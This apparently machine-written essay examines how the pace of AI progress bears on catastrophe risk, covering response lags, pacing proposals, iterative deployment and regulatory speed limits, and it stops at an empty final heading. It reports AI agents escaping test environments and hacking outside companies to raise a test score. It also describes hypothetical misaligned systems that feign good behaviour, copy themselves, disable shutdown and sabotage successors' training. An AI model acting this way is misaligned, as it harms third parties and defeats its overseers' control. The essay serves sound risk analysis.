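# How the Speed of AI Progress Affects the Risk of Catastrophe

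## What the speed of AI progress means and how it bears on risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) is improving quickly, and many people who build and study it think it could cause a catastrophe, such as mass death or a lasting loss of human control over human affairs. Capability growth is the rate at which the most advanced AI systems gain abilities, as distinct from how capable they are now. This rate may affect the risk of catastrophe even if the eventual systems are the same, because people need time to study a new capability, defend against it and write laws about it.

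Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the AI developer Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk from AI depends on how developers build it and how societies govern it. He rejects the view that developing AI is like rolling dice with a set chance of disaster. Pace would matter little if the risk were fixed, but if Amodei is right, it matters how long building and governing AI take.

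### Five routes to catastrophe

Loss of control occurs when AI systems pursue goals their developers didn't intend and people can no longer stop or correct them. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of rules for limiting the pace of AI, counts only loss of control as catastrophe. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause large-scale harm, for instance through cyberattacks on infrastructure or the design of biological weapons.

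A seizure of power happens when a small group, inside or outside government, uses AI to take over a state. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* gives the example of a fully automated drone army, which would carry out unlawful orders that human soldiers might refuse. War between states becomes more likely if AI undermines deterrence. If AI made a government's missile submarines easy to find, that government might strike first for fear of losing its ability to retaliate.

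In gradual erosion, AI takes over work, decisions and culture piece by piece, without a single decisive moment, until people have little influence left. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts the usual picture of one decisive event with a slower process in which smaller harms build up until they pass a critical threshold. The five routes can also lead to one another. For example, a misused cyberweapon could start a war.

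### Four meanings of "speed"

"Speed" sometimes means the date when a capability first exists. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, reports that the median date AI researchers gave for machines able to do most human jobs moved from 2060 to 2047 between two surveys a year apart. Some forecasts are now much earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI.

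The rate of growth around that date is a separate quantity. Lifland and his co-authors treat it separately, discussing both the 2027 date and an estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. AI could reach the same level on the same date by very different paths. Systems might improve steadily for a decade, or they might stall for nine years and make the same progress in the tenth, leaving anyone preparing a response with very little to study until the last few months. Growth after the date matters too. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly matching skilled people to far surpassing them. Gan borrows an estimate that, at full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to beating top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

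A growth rate is an average, so it can hide sudden jumps. One possible cause of a jump is a compute overhang, a build-up of unused computing power that lets developers run a new method at full scale immediately. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), lists "less opportunity to respond" among the drawbacks of such an overhang. Jumps are also the hardest kind of progress to forecast because, as Sarma and co-authors point out, extending a trend assumes that nothing will break it.

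Speed can also mean how quickly a capability spreads into use. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the first existence of a capability, its deployment in widely used products, and the onset of measurable effects on society. Decades can separate these stages. American factories saw sector-wide productivity gains from electricity two to four decades after they first adopted it. Early adoption can be much faster, as when ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

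Which meaning of speed matters most depends on the route to catastrophe. Loss of control may require only that the capability exists, because a system could escape its developer's control before any customer has used it. Gradual erosion of human influence requires adoption, because people lose influence only where institutions hand work and decisions over to AI.

### The response lag

The response lag is the time between when a capability arrives and when a safeguard, law or defence against its dangers starts to work. Capability keeps growing during the lag.

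Suppose, as an illustration rather than a forecast, that some measure of AI capability doubles every 7 months and that a law takes 24 months to write and bring into force. The measure doubles about 3.4 times in that period, so it is about 11 times higher when the law takes effect than when drafting began. If the measure doubles every 4 months, it doubles six times and is 64 times higher. In general, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/d), where L is the lag between the start of drafting and the law taking effect, and d is the doubling time.

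| Time the response takes | Growth if capability doubles every 7 months | Growth if capability doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 24 months | 11 times | 64 times |

Shortening the doubling time from 7 months to 4 only modestly increases how far AI advances during a response that takes half a year. For a law that takes two years to pass, the difference is sixfold, which is why legislatures feature so heavily in arguments about pace. With a 4-month doubling time, lawmakers would have to finish in just under 14 months to be no further behind than if they had taken two years with a 7-month doubling time.

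Both doubling times come from work by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Sarma and co-authors give 7 months for 2019 to 2025, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives 4 months. These are doubling times for the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, timed by how long a human expert needs, at which an AI system should succeed with a given reliability, often 50 percent. In December 2025 METR put the time horizon of one leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, at nearly five hours. From five hours, an elevenfold increase gives about 54 hours, well over a working week, and a 64-fold increase gives 320 hours, or eight working weeks.

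A factor of 64 in the time horizon does not mean 64 times the danger. The time horizon is measured mostly on software tasks, and a catastrophe might require abilities that improve more slowly. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful, and the models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, as Newsroom America reports. A 50% success rate may also be far too low for an attacker who gets only one attempt.

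A small rise in the score could also bring a large rise in danger, because someone trying to build a weapon may gain almost nothing from an AI that helps with half the steps and a great deal from one that supplies the last missing step. Danger also depends on what systems are inclined to do and on the safeguards around them. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies in pursuit of a higher score on a cybersecurity test. The damage was small, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that agents with the same faulty aims and greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe. The table above therefore shows how far a response trails behind the systems it addresses, but not how much harm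 results.

### Why one driver can act on every route

A change in pace can affect all five routes because the responses to all of them take time. Researchers have to run experiments on how models behave before they can make the models safer. Companies have to repair vulnerable software, and their customers have to install the repairs. Legislatures have to pass limits on autonomous weapons, and rival states have to negotiate agreements and find ways to check compliance. Workers displaced by AI need new jobs or other sources of income. Axios reports that after the July break-in, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said developers might have to pace AI to allow "enough time for society to harden".

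Even assessing the current state of AI takes time. A large group of scientists published the International AI Safety Report in January 2025 as an annual survey, but it needed two updates before the end of the year because capabilities had advanced. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

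AI can also speed up the responses. A candidate drug, for example, typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European regulatory pipeline, but Amodei thinks AI simulation could soon replace many of the slow experiments involved. He also expects AI to help with safety research. The formula depends on the ratio of the lag to the doubling time, so if AI halves both, the response is no further behind than before. That may well happen where the work consists of writing code or reading scientific papers. It looks less likely where the delay comes from waiting for patients to recover, for a legislature to agree or for voters to change their minds. Faster progress therefore need not affect the five routes equally, and some writers think it has the opposite effect on gradual erosion.

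### Collingridge's dilemma

Even if legislatures acted faster, lawmakers would still need to know what to legislate about. The technology policy researcher David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still change its course easily, but they cannot foresee its harms. By the time the harms are plain, businesses and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

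Amodei applies the dilemma to AI policy in 2023 and 2024. Anthropic expected that AI might help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but it could not tell what form these risks would take or how to test for them. Rules written then might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. The company therefore backed transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, hoping the evidence would support better-targeted laws later. By 2026 Amodei thought the risks were clear enough to justify mandatory testing and letting governments block a release. He also worried that the first government actions were at least a year behind the technology. Anthropic has an interest in how AI is regulated, though here its chief executive was asking for stricter rules.

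After a technology's harms become visible and before it becomes hard to change, people have a period in which they can act on good information. Fast capability growth can shorten this period. But a technology becomes entrenched more through use than through capability, so slow adoption would make the period longer even if the systems improved quickly. Collingridge's remedy was to favour technologies that advance in small steps and stay easy to alter, so that people learn from mistakes while the mistakes are still minor.

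### State hazard and step hazard

Response lags and Collingridge's dilemma both seem to favour going slowly, but Bostrom's distinction in *Superintelligence* between state hazard and step hazard complicates this. State hazard is danger that builds up with time spent in a vulnerable condition. For example, the chance of a fire in a house with faulty wiring mounts until the wiring is repaired. Step hazard is danger that comes with each advance, however long the advance takes. For example, the risk in landing an aircraft hardly depends on how long the flight lasted.

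Writers disagree about whether AI is a state risk or a step risk. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* calls AI perhaps the clearest example of a step risk and asteroid strikes a typical state risk, since a strike by 2030 is always more likely than a strike by 2029. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, also treats the creation of superintelligent AI as a single dangerous event. Gan argues that AI development involves both kinds of hazard. There is state hazard because a deployed model can act against its developers' intentions on any day it is in use, and training a stronger model with unknown properties adds step hazard. Gan's view fits present conditions better, since capable agents are already in use and have broken out of a test.

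Gan observes that slowing down, by itself, adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged, because it spreads the same advances over more months. A complete pause stops step hazard while it lasts, but the models already in use keep adding state hazard. If nobody learned anything in the extra months, slower progress would make matters worse. The case for delay depends on safety research making each later month and step less dangerous, and on how much protection a month of that research provides, which Gan notes nobody has measured.

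There are five views on these questions. One is that faster progress raises the risk on every route, because every kind of response falls further behind. Supporters of iterative deployment put more weight on developers releasing AI in many small steps, so that they and everyone else can learn from each. Some writers on gradual erosion argue that slow progress makes that route worse, because people get used to each small loss of influence and never find an occasion to resist. Critics of delay reply that waiting is also harmful. For example, other hazards build up in the meantime, and people die whom better medicine might have saved. Sceptics of rapid transformation think that how fast AI is adopted matters more than how fast its capabilities improve, and that adoption will be slow enough for institutions to adjust.

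## The case that faster progress raises every kind of catastrophe risk

Much of the recent pressure to slow AI down comes from people who build it. Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons to slow down. The first is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about that summer, which he attributes mainly to AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building their successors. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and Amodei fears it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the resulting systems. The second is the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Faster progress leaves developers less time to correct faulty aims before agents become that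 capable.

Amodei therefore proposes pacing, which means deliberately holding capability growth to a chosen rate without necessarily stopping it. He thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when an open letter called for one, because the models of the time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying them for later dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. His point about 2023 is convincing for alignment research but less so for other preparations. For instance, companies could have used a pause to protect their models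 from theft, which did not require advanced models.

In July 2026, two months before the essay, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatories on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,386, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories see a real risk that progress accelerates "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that would make a deliberate slowdown possible, since competition discourages any single company or country from slowing alone. They do not yet ask anyone to slow down. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the developer Safe Superintelligence, added that the approach works only if it is international, and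 that a bad implementation could make things worse.

The signatories see AI development from the inside, so their alarm deserves weight. A common pace would also suit companies already ahead, and Amodei says coordination would let developers do safety work without giving up commercial advantage. Neither document measures how much risk a faster pace adds.

### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make the broadest version of the case in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They ask readers to imagine that all the scientific, technological and political changes of 1925 to 2025 had happened in the ten years after 1925. Physicists would have discovered nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the first atomic bomb test would have followed about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to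 answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that they would probably have chosen a very different and far riskier course if forced to decide within 24 hours.

Faster progress is dangerous because some parts of life, such as how people think, negotiate and learn, do not speed up with it. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the effect to living through a century of technological change while awake for only 1 hour and 40 minutes a day.

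They think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. In their model, this requires total research effort to grow about 600-fold over the ten years. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, but they estimate that the research effort AI systems could supply grows at least 25-fold a year. Their conservative scenario assumes that once AI matches human researchers, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. That leaves a wide margin for delays from slow laboratory experiments and scarce equipment. However, no past field has received such a large increase in research effort without matching growth in its other inputs, so nobody knows how well the model fits.

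### Loss of control

Developers make a model safer by testing it, changing how they train it and testing again. Suppose each round takes three months. If a new generation of models arrives every year, developers get four rounds per generation. If one arrives every four months, they complete only one round and start the next generation with little idea whether the last fix worked. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic rests the basic case for restraint on this need for time at each stage.

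A safety method that worked on one generation of AI may also fail on the next. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that developers have relied on people to spot bad behaviour and penalise it in training, an approach that stops working once people can no longer follow what the system is doing. A capable system with faulty aims could behave well until it had a chance to gain power. By the time anyone noticed the problem, the system might have copied itself and disabled the means of shutting it down.

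Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, said in a talk at Anthropic in September 2023 that progress could accelerate most when AI becomes able to automate AI research. Around the same time, extremely dangerous abilities might emerge and existing alignment methods might begin to break down. He thought it possible that AI software would then improve ten times faster, producing a jump in one year almost as large as the one from GPT-2, which wrote barely coherent text in 2019, to GPT-4 in 2023. Systems with slightly faulty aims might also sabotage the training of their successors.

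Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, warned in November 2026 that faster development makes an AI takeover more likely. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he told a Toronto audience the chance of a takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In an interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers move at full speed. He also saw about a one in three chance that superintelligence (AI much better than people at almost everything) would exist within a year if development did not slow down.

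Christiano thinks developers would probably lose control at some point during a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI systems quickly build ever better AI systems, and that slowing down partway through would be very hard. If a company held back a dangerous system, others might steal it or the techniques behind it. He also doubts that companies assess risk well enough to notice when things begin to go wrong. He therefore wants them to stop improving their algorithms until they have secured what they already have. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I think they should stop that right now."

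Christiano's percentages are judgements, and they mix two effects of speed. A slowdown would lower the risk of takeover within a year even if it only delayed the same takeover. The case against speed depends on whether superintelligence would be less dangerous if it came later. His reasons suggest it would, provided that companies used the delay to improve security and learn to recognise warning signs.

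### Misuse

An attacker needs access to a capable model and one unprotected target, while defenders have to protect everyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend defending against engineered diseases by stockpiling protective equipment, installing germ-killing ultraviolet lights indoors, and building systems to track new pathogens. AI could help design all of these quickly, but somebody still has to manufacture and install them. Swarms of small armed drones pose a similar problem, since they currently cost far less to build and operate than to defend against.

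Faster progress increases the number of threats that are undefended at any one time. Suppose a new kind of threat appears every three years, and a defence against each takes three years to install. On average, the world faces one undefended threat at a time. If threats appear ten times as often and installation takes just as long, it faces ten at once, and an attacker can choose among them.

The mechanism is weaker for software, because owners can use the same tools as attackers to find flaws. But Dawn Song, who leads AI research at Meta, warned in a comment on the employees' statement that AI agents can now discover and exploit real vulnerabilities, and that without suitable safeguards this could enable cyberattacks at scale.

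### Seizure of power

When progress is fast, a short lead in time becomes a large lead in capability. The formula for the response lag, 2^(L/d), also gives the size of this lead if L is the leader's head start. With a six-month head start, the leader's systems score 1.8 times as high if capability doubles every 7 months, 2.8 times as high if it doubles every 4 months, and 64 times as high if it doubles every month. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that if growth keeps accelerating, the gap widens even when everyone follows the same path, because the leader reaches each period of faster growth first.

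A leader far ahead of its rivals could replace soldiers and officials, who may refuse orders, with machines that obey. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a frontier company could even build an automated force from nothing, and do so very quickly once robots were building the factories. Slower progress would give rivals time to acquire comparable systems, and give courts and legislators more time to notice what the leader was doing. Davidson notes that advances in software are much harder to observe than purchases of computer chips, so outsiders might see little if progress were fast.

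All this assumes that the leader can keep its lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites analysts who think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. Theft would make it harder for one group to dominate, but would also give more groups access to dangerous systems and make a later slowdown harder to enforce.

### War between states

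A state that fears falling hopelessly behind a rival may attack while it still can. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that superintelligence would speed up all later military innovation, so some leaders might take preventive action against a state about to acquire it. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, finds that an attack is most likely if leaders believe human-level AI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first (quoted in the newsletter Import AI). Because this risk depends on what leaders believe, talk of a race could make war more likely even if progress turned out to be slow.

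Rendall and colleagues give several reasons a state might not attack: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, a cyberattack might not stop a rival's programme, and both China and the United States have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if one side could plainly see the other's AI undergoing an intelligence explosion.

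War could also start by accident. A race would speed up the automation of weapons and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. States can't reliably count or compare AI capabilities as they can planes and missiles, so both sides might believe they would win. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures that protect a nuclear arsenal. Rendall and colleagues answer that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire.

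Very fast progress might, however, make preventive war less likely, because a government cannot attack a programme to prevent an advance it has not noticed. The research institute IAPS judges in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond, whereas an unexpected jump might catch it unawares. The danger of preventive war may therefore be greatest at intermediate speeds. But a jump too sudden for a foreign intelligence service to notice would also leave almost no time to check that the new system was safe.

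*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House, includes another argument for speed. Its contributors disagree about whether the greatest risks come from the race itself or from the ambiguous period before human-level AI arrives. One of them, Sarah Kreps, argues that faster development could make relations between states more stable. If the main danger is uncertainty about who is ahead, getting through that period quickly has some appeal. This assumes that the uncertainty ends when the technology arrives, which is doubtful if capabilities keep changing rapidly afterwards.

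### Gradual erosion

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. Legislatures usually learn by passing a law, watching what happens and amending it. If technology moved ten times faster, a government with a four-year term would face forty years' worth of change before the next election. Ministries and companies might hand many decisions to AI systems before anyone had seen the effects of the first few, and it would be hard to take those decisions back once the staff who used to make them had left.

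Speed probably matters least here, because the main cause is competition. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe people voluntarily and gradually handing influence to systems more competent than they are, under pressure from rivals who do the same. That pressure exists at any pace of progress, and some writers think people resist it less when change is slow.

### Finishing before rivals can join

One objection is that speed could help a responsible developer finish before anyone else can compete. A developer with no serious rivals would face less pressure to compromise on safety than one with four, and might then prevent others from building dangerous systems. It also matters who finishes first. Anthropic argues that whether the transition to advanced AI goes well depends partly on where the most capable systems are built first, and that democratically elected governments should be responsible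 for them.

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman argue that a state can race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war only if its rivals do not understand what is at stake, if it can keep the work secret, or if its rivals believe they can win. The first condition contradicts the reason for racing, since a state that understands what is at stake should expect its rivals to understand it too. The scale of the work makes secrecy unlikely. Rivals will believe they can win only if the race is close, which is what a leader who wants to finish alone is trying to avoid.

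Even a state that avoided war would have to keep control of its AI system and then stop the few people in charge of it from dominating their own country. As an illustration, if the state had an 80% chance of avoiding each of these three dangers, it would have about a 51% chance of avoiding them all. Rendall and colleagues add that the winner might not be the United States, and that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so an American sprint could push China into racing.

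Some of these dangers depend on how countries behave as well as on how fast AI progresses. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) proposes that the United States try to convince rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage against them, which might keep them from attacking even if it pulled ahead. But the incentives may be hard to change. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a game-theory paper from RAND, first models the American and Chinese programmes as a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. In this model, each country does better by undermining the other, whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Later versions of the model add repeated rounds, which can make cooperation easier to sustain because each side can punish the other for cheating.

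Finishing first depends on how fast the leader moves compared with its rivals, so if everyone speeds up together, the leader gains no extra months. Amodei relies on this distinction between relative and overall speed when he argues both for slowing down and for keeping authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. His position is consistent as long as the slowdown applies to rivals too or the leader has months to spare. Otherwise, he has to choose between a safer pace and the lead.

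### Every route and the total risk

Very fast progress may lower the risk of preventive war, which would disprove the claim that speed raises every kind of catastrophe risk. Pacing AI progress could still be justified without that claim. If faster progress added three percentage points to the risk of losing control and took one point off the risk of war, the combined risk would still rise, provided the two did not overlap much. Speed could also make gradual erosion less likely simply because an AI takeover, which would be worse, happened first.

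Risk per year and overall risk can also move in opposite directions. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a technology explosion to significantly raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe for many years, but they say they are not arguing that rapid progress would be worse than progress at the usual rate. These views are compatible because faster progress packs the same advances into fewer years.

Suppose a century of technological progress at the usual pace carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year, or about 9.5% over the hundred years. The same progress in ten years might carry any of these risks:

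| Yearly risk during the fast decade | Risk over the whole decade |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% |
| 2% | 18.3% |

At 0.5% a year, each year is five times as dangerous as before, but the whole passage is only about half as risky. In this example, speed raises the overall risk only if it makes each year more than about ten times as dangerous. Amodei's claim that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk is therefore stronger than MacAskill and Moorhouse's, because it holds only if the work done in that time prevents more harm than the added time brings.

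## The case for releasing AI gradually so that society can adapt

Extra time is more useful when people have real systems to learn from. Supporters of iterative deployment, or release in small steps, think that developers, users and lawmakers learn little about a technology until people are using it. On this view, the best preparation for very capable AI is experience with slightly less capable AI. Some supporters therefore want takeoff to start early and proceed slowly.

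### From GPT-2 to limits on superintelligence

OpenAI is the best-known advocate of this strategy. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2 but held back the full model, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It published a small version first, then larger ones while it watched for misuse, and released the full model that November. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls the worry about GPT-2 misplaced, but says it led OpenAI to iterative deployment, which he counts among the most important things the company has figured out.

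By 2023 OpenAI was applying the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI systems generally smarter than humans. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that a gradual transition to AGI would be better than a sudden one, because releasing weaker versions first would mean fewer situations where people had only one chance to get something right. OpenAI expected the final stages to go quickly even if the transition began slowly, and thought developers might need to slow down together at critical moments.

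OpenAI also said it would significantly change its plans if the harms of release, such as helping malicious users or accelerating an unsafe race, came to outweigh the benefits. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared this statement to ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat.

OpenAI has since shown some willingness to stop. In September 2026 it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped an isolated training environment. It says the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Altman endorsed pacing that month, saying it would be worth it to maintain confidence in American developers (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*).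 Three weeks later he pushed back against Anthropic's call for slower development, arguing that AI's benefits far outweigh the misuse, scams and hacks (Revell, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*). In November he told a conference that contact with reality was the only known way to make AI safe, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026, *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全*).

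On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out the company's latest position in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to keep building smarter AI but limit how far superintelligence can exceed people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Their proposal would require evidence before a release, whereas iterative deployment produces much of its evidence afterward.

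### What each release should supply

A company might release a model that can carry out simple hacking tasks but not complicated ones, and within weeks some customers might try to use it for fraud or theft. Because the model runs on the company's own computers, staff can spot tricks that their testers never thought of, block them and close the accounts. OpenAI considers such surprises very important, observing that most expert predictions about AI have been wrong so far.

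Meanwhile, other people find out what the model can do. A hospital manager who has watched the model break into a practice network is more likely to pay for repairs to the hospital's own network. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* compares this adaptation to the history of the car, which became broadly beneficial only because societies built systems around it, such as seatbelts.

The weak hacking model also gives lawmakers a concrete problem to address. If a law takes two years and a much more dangerous model arrives two years after the weak one, the law will be ready in time, whereas it would come two years late if lawmakers had seen nothing until the dangerous model appeared.

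The company then uses what went wrong to correct its next model. OpenAI's early language model GPT-3 often failed to do what users asked, and the company later built InstructGPT and ChatGPT, which followed instructions better. OpenAI says its best safety work has come from working with its most capable models. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* adds that theory and laboratory experiments can't anticipate every problem.

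Altman described recent break-ins by OpenAI's agents as lessons of this kind, 凤凰网 reports, but they support his case less than he suggests. One victim was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, attributes that attack to unreleased AI. Developers did learn from a real incident, but no customer had to use a product first. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* also notes that learning from products in use suits OpenAI's commercial strategy. That doesn't make the strategy wrong, but a company that profits from each release should be able to show what it changed as a result.

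### Compute overhang

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI considered whether AGI would come soon or late, and whether takeoff would be fast or slow. Many at the company thought the safest of the four combinations was an early AGI with a slow takeoff. They expected an early start to make coordination easier and to reduce the compute overhang, the unused computing power that could allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

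Suppose the computing power available for AI doubles every year. If developers use all of it to train a new model each year, each model uses twice as much as the last. If they stop for four years while chip factories keep running, the next model can use 16 times as much as the last one, and they will have skipped three intermediate models that they could have studied.

An early start also leaves less time before takeoff, so it makes sense only if time during takeoff is more valuable. For example, an early start might allow four years of preparation and a two-year takeoff, while a late start might allow seven years of preparation and a six-month takeoff. The early start adds 18 months to the takeoff but loses 36 months of preparation, so it is better only if a month during takeoff is worth more than two months before it. That may well be true of alignment research, since Amodei thinks researchers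 could have learned little from the models of 2023. It seems less likely to be true of building protective equipment or negotiating treaties.

The weak point is that building AI early also increases the supply of computing power. Successful products attract investors and rivals, who pay for more chips and data centres. Altman himself describes OpenAI as "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" and pushing to build data centres around the world.

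In the example above, the supply might double every year only because AI products bring in money, and would otherwise double every two years. After a four-year pause, developers could jump straight to four times the old level. Without the pause, they would have reached that level in two years and 16 times the old level in four. The pause makes the increase to four times the old level more abrupt, but also delays it by two years.

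New rivals also make coordination harder. Constantin reports that OpenAI now argues the industry needs shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. The overhang argument is more convincing as a warning about pausing today, when the data centres already exist, than as a reason to have started early.

### Learning by doing and learning by waiting

OpenAI emphasises what people learn by using AI, but people also learn as time passes. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) analyses how a regulator should combine the two. The regulator can scale a technology up and observe the effects (learning by doing), or keep it at its present scale while evidence comes in (learning by waiting). Scaling up may spread something harmful that nobody can withdraw, while waiting delays the benefits.

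A simple example shows why irreversibility makes waiting valuable. Suppose a technology has an 80% chance of being safe. At full scale it produces benefits worth 10 a year if it is safe and harm worth 30 a year if it isn't, so its expected value is 2 a year. Suppose also that after one year, whichever policy they choose, people will know whether it is safe. The expected values over ten years are:

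| Policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Full release now, with no way to withdraw it | 20 |
| Full release now, withdrawn after a year if unsafe | 74 |
| Wait a year, then full release only if safe | 72 |
| Irreversible release at a tenth of full scale, then full release only if safe | 66.8 |

If people can withdraw the technology, releasing it immediately is slightly better than waiting. If they can't, waiting is worth more than three times as much as releasing it immediately. The small release does almost as well as waiting, and it would be the best irreversible option if people could learn only by using the technology. The case for iterative deployment depends on people having to use the technology to learn.

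In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a company decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale back down. At the start, nobody knows whether the technology is beneficial or harmful. The company may learn things the regulator doesn't know. It also gains disproportionately from success or bears less than its share of the harm, so it tends to favour scaling up faster than society would like.

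An adaptive speed limit is a cap on the level the company may reach in each period. The company pays nothing if it stays within the cap and faces a prohibitive penalty if it exceeds it. To set the cap, the regulator works out what path she would choose if she controlled the technology directly and had only her own information. In symbols, she chooses levels ℓ₁ ≤ ℓ₂ ≤ … ≤ ℓ_T to maximise the expected value of

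Σ β^(t−1) V(μ, ℓ_t),

where V is the expected benefit to society in period t, μ is the current probability that the technology is beneficial, and β gives less weight to later periods. She raises the cap faster when the evidence is reassuring and holds it steady when it isn't.

The paper's first theorem shows that the speed limit gives society the best outcome that any system of taxes, subsidies or bans can guarantee, whatever the company learns privately and however strongly it favours speed. If the company knows no more than the regulator, she can't do better than steering the technology herself, so no rule can guarantee a better outcome than that. If the company knows more, the speed limit still does at least as well. A company biased towards speed will go slower than the limit only if it has good reason to fear harm, and in that case society would want it to go slower too.

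The second theorem, which assumes a finite number of technology levels, shows that among the rules with this guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator never has reason to abandon partway. This matters because a company that expects the government to relent may ignore a rule or plan around it.

The theorems assume a single company, and a regulator who can observe how far it has scaled the technology and can enforce the cap. AI has many developers in several countries, so capping one might give the lead to another. The theorems also don't determine how high the cap should be. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave that to democratic debate, along with who should set the cap and how to enforce it. They add that their results still hold if people can use the extra time to make the technology safer as well as to learn about it.

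Koh and Sanguanmoo argued in June 2026 that the 2023 call for a pause was, in hindsight, premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. The next month, OpenAI disclosed break-ins by its agents.

### When lessons come too late

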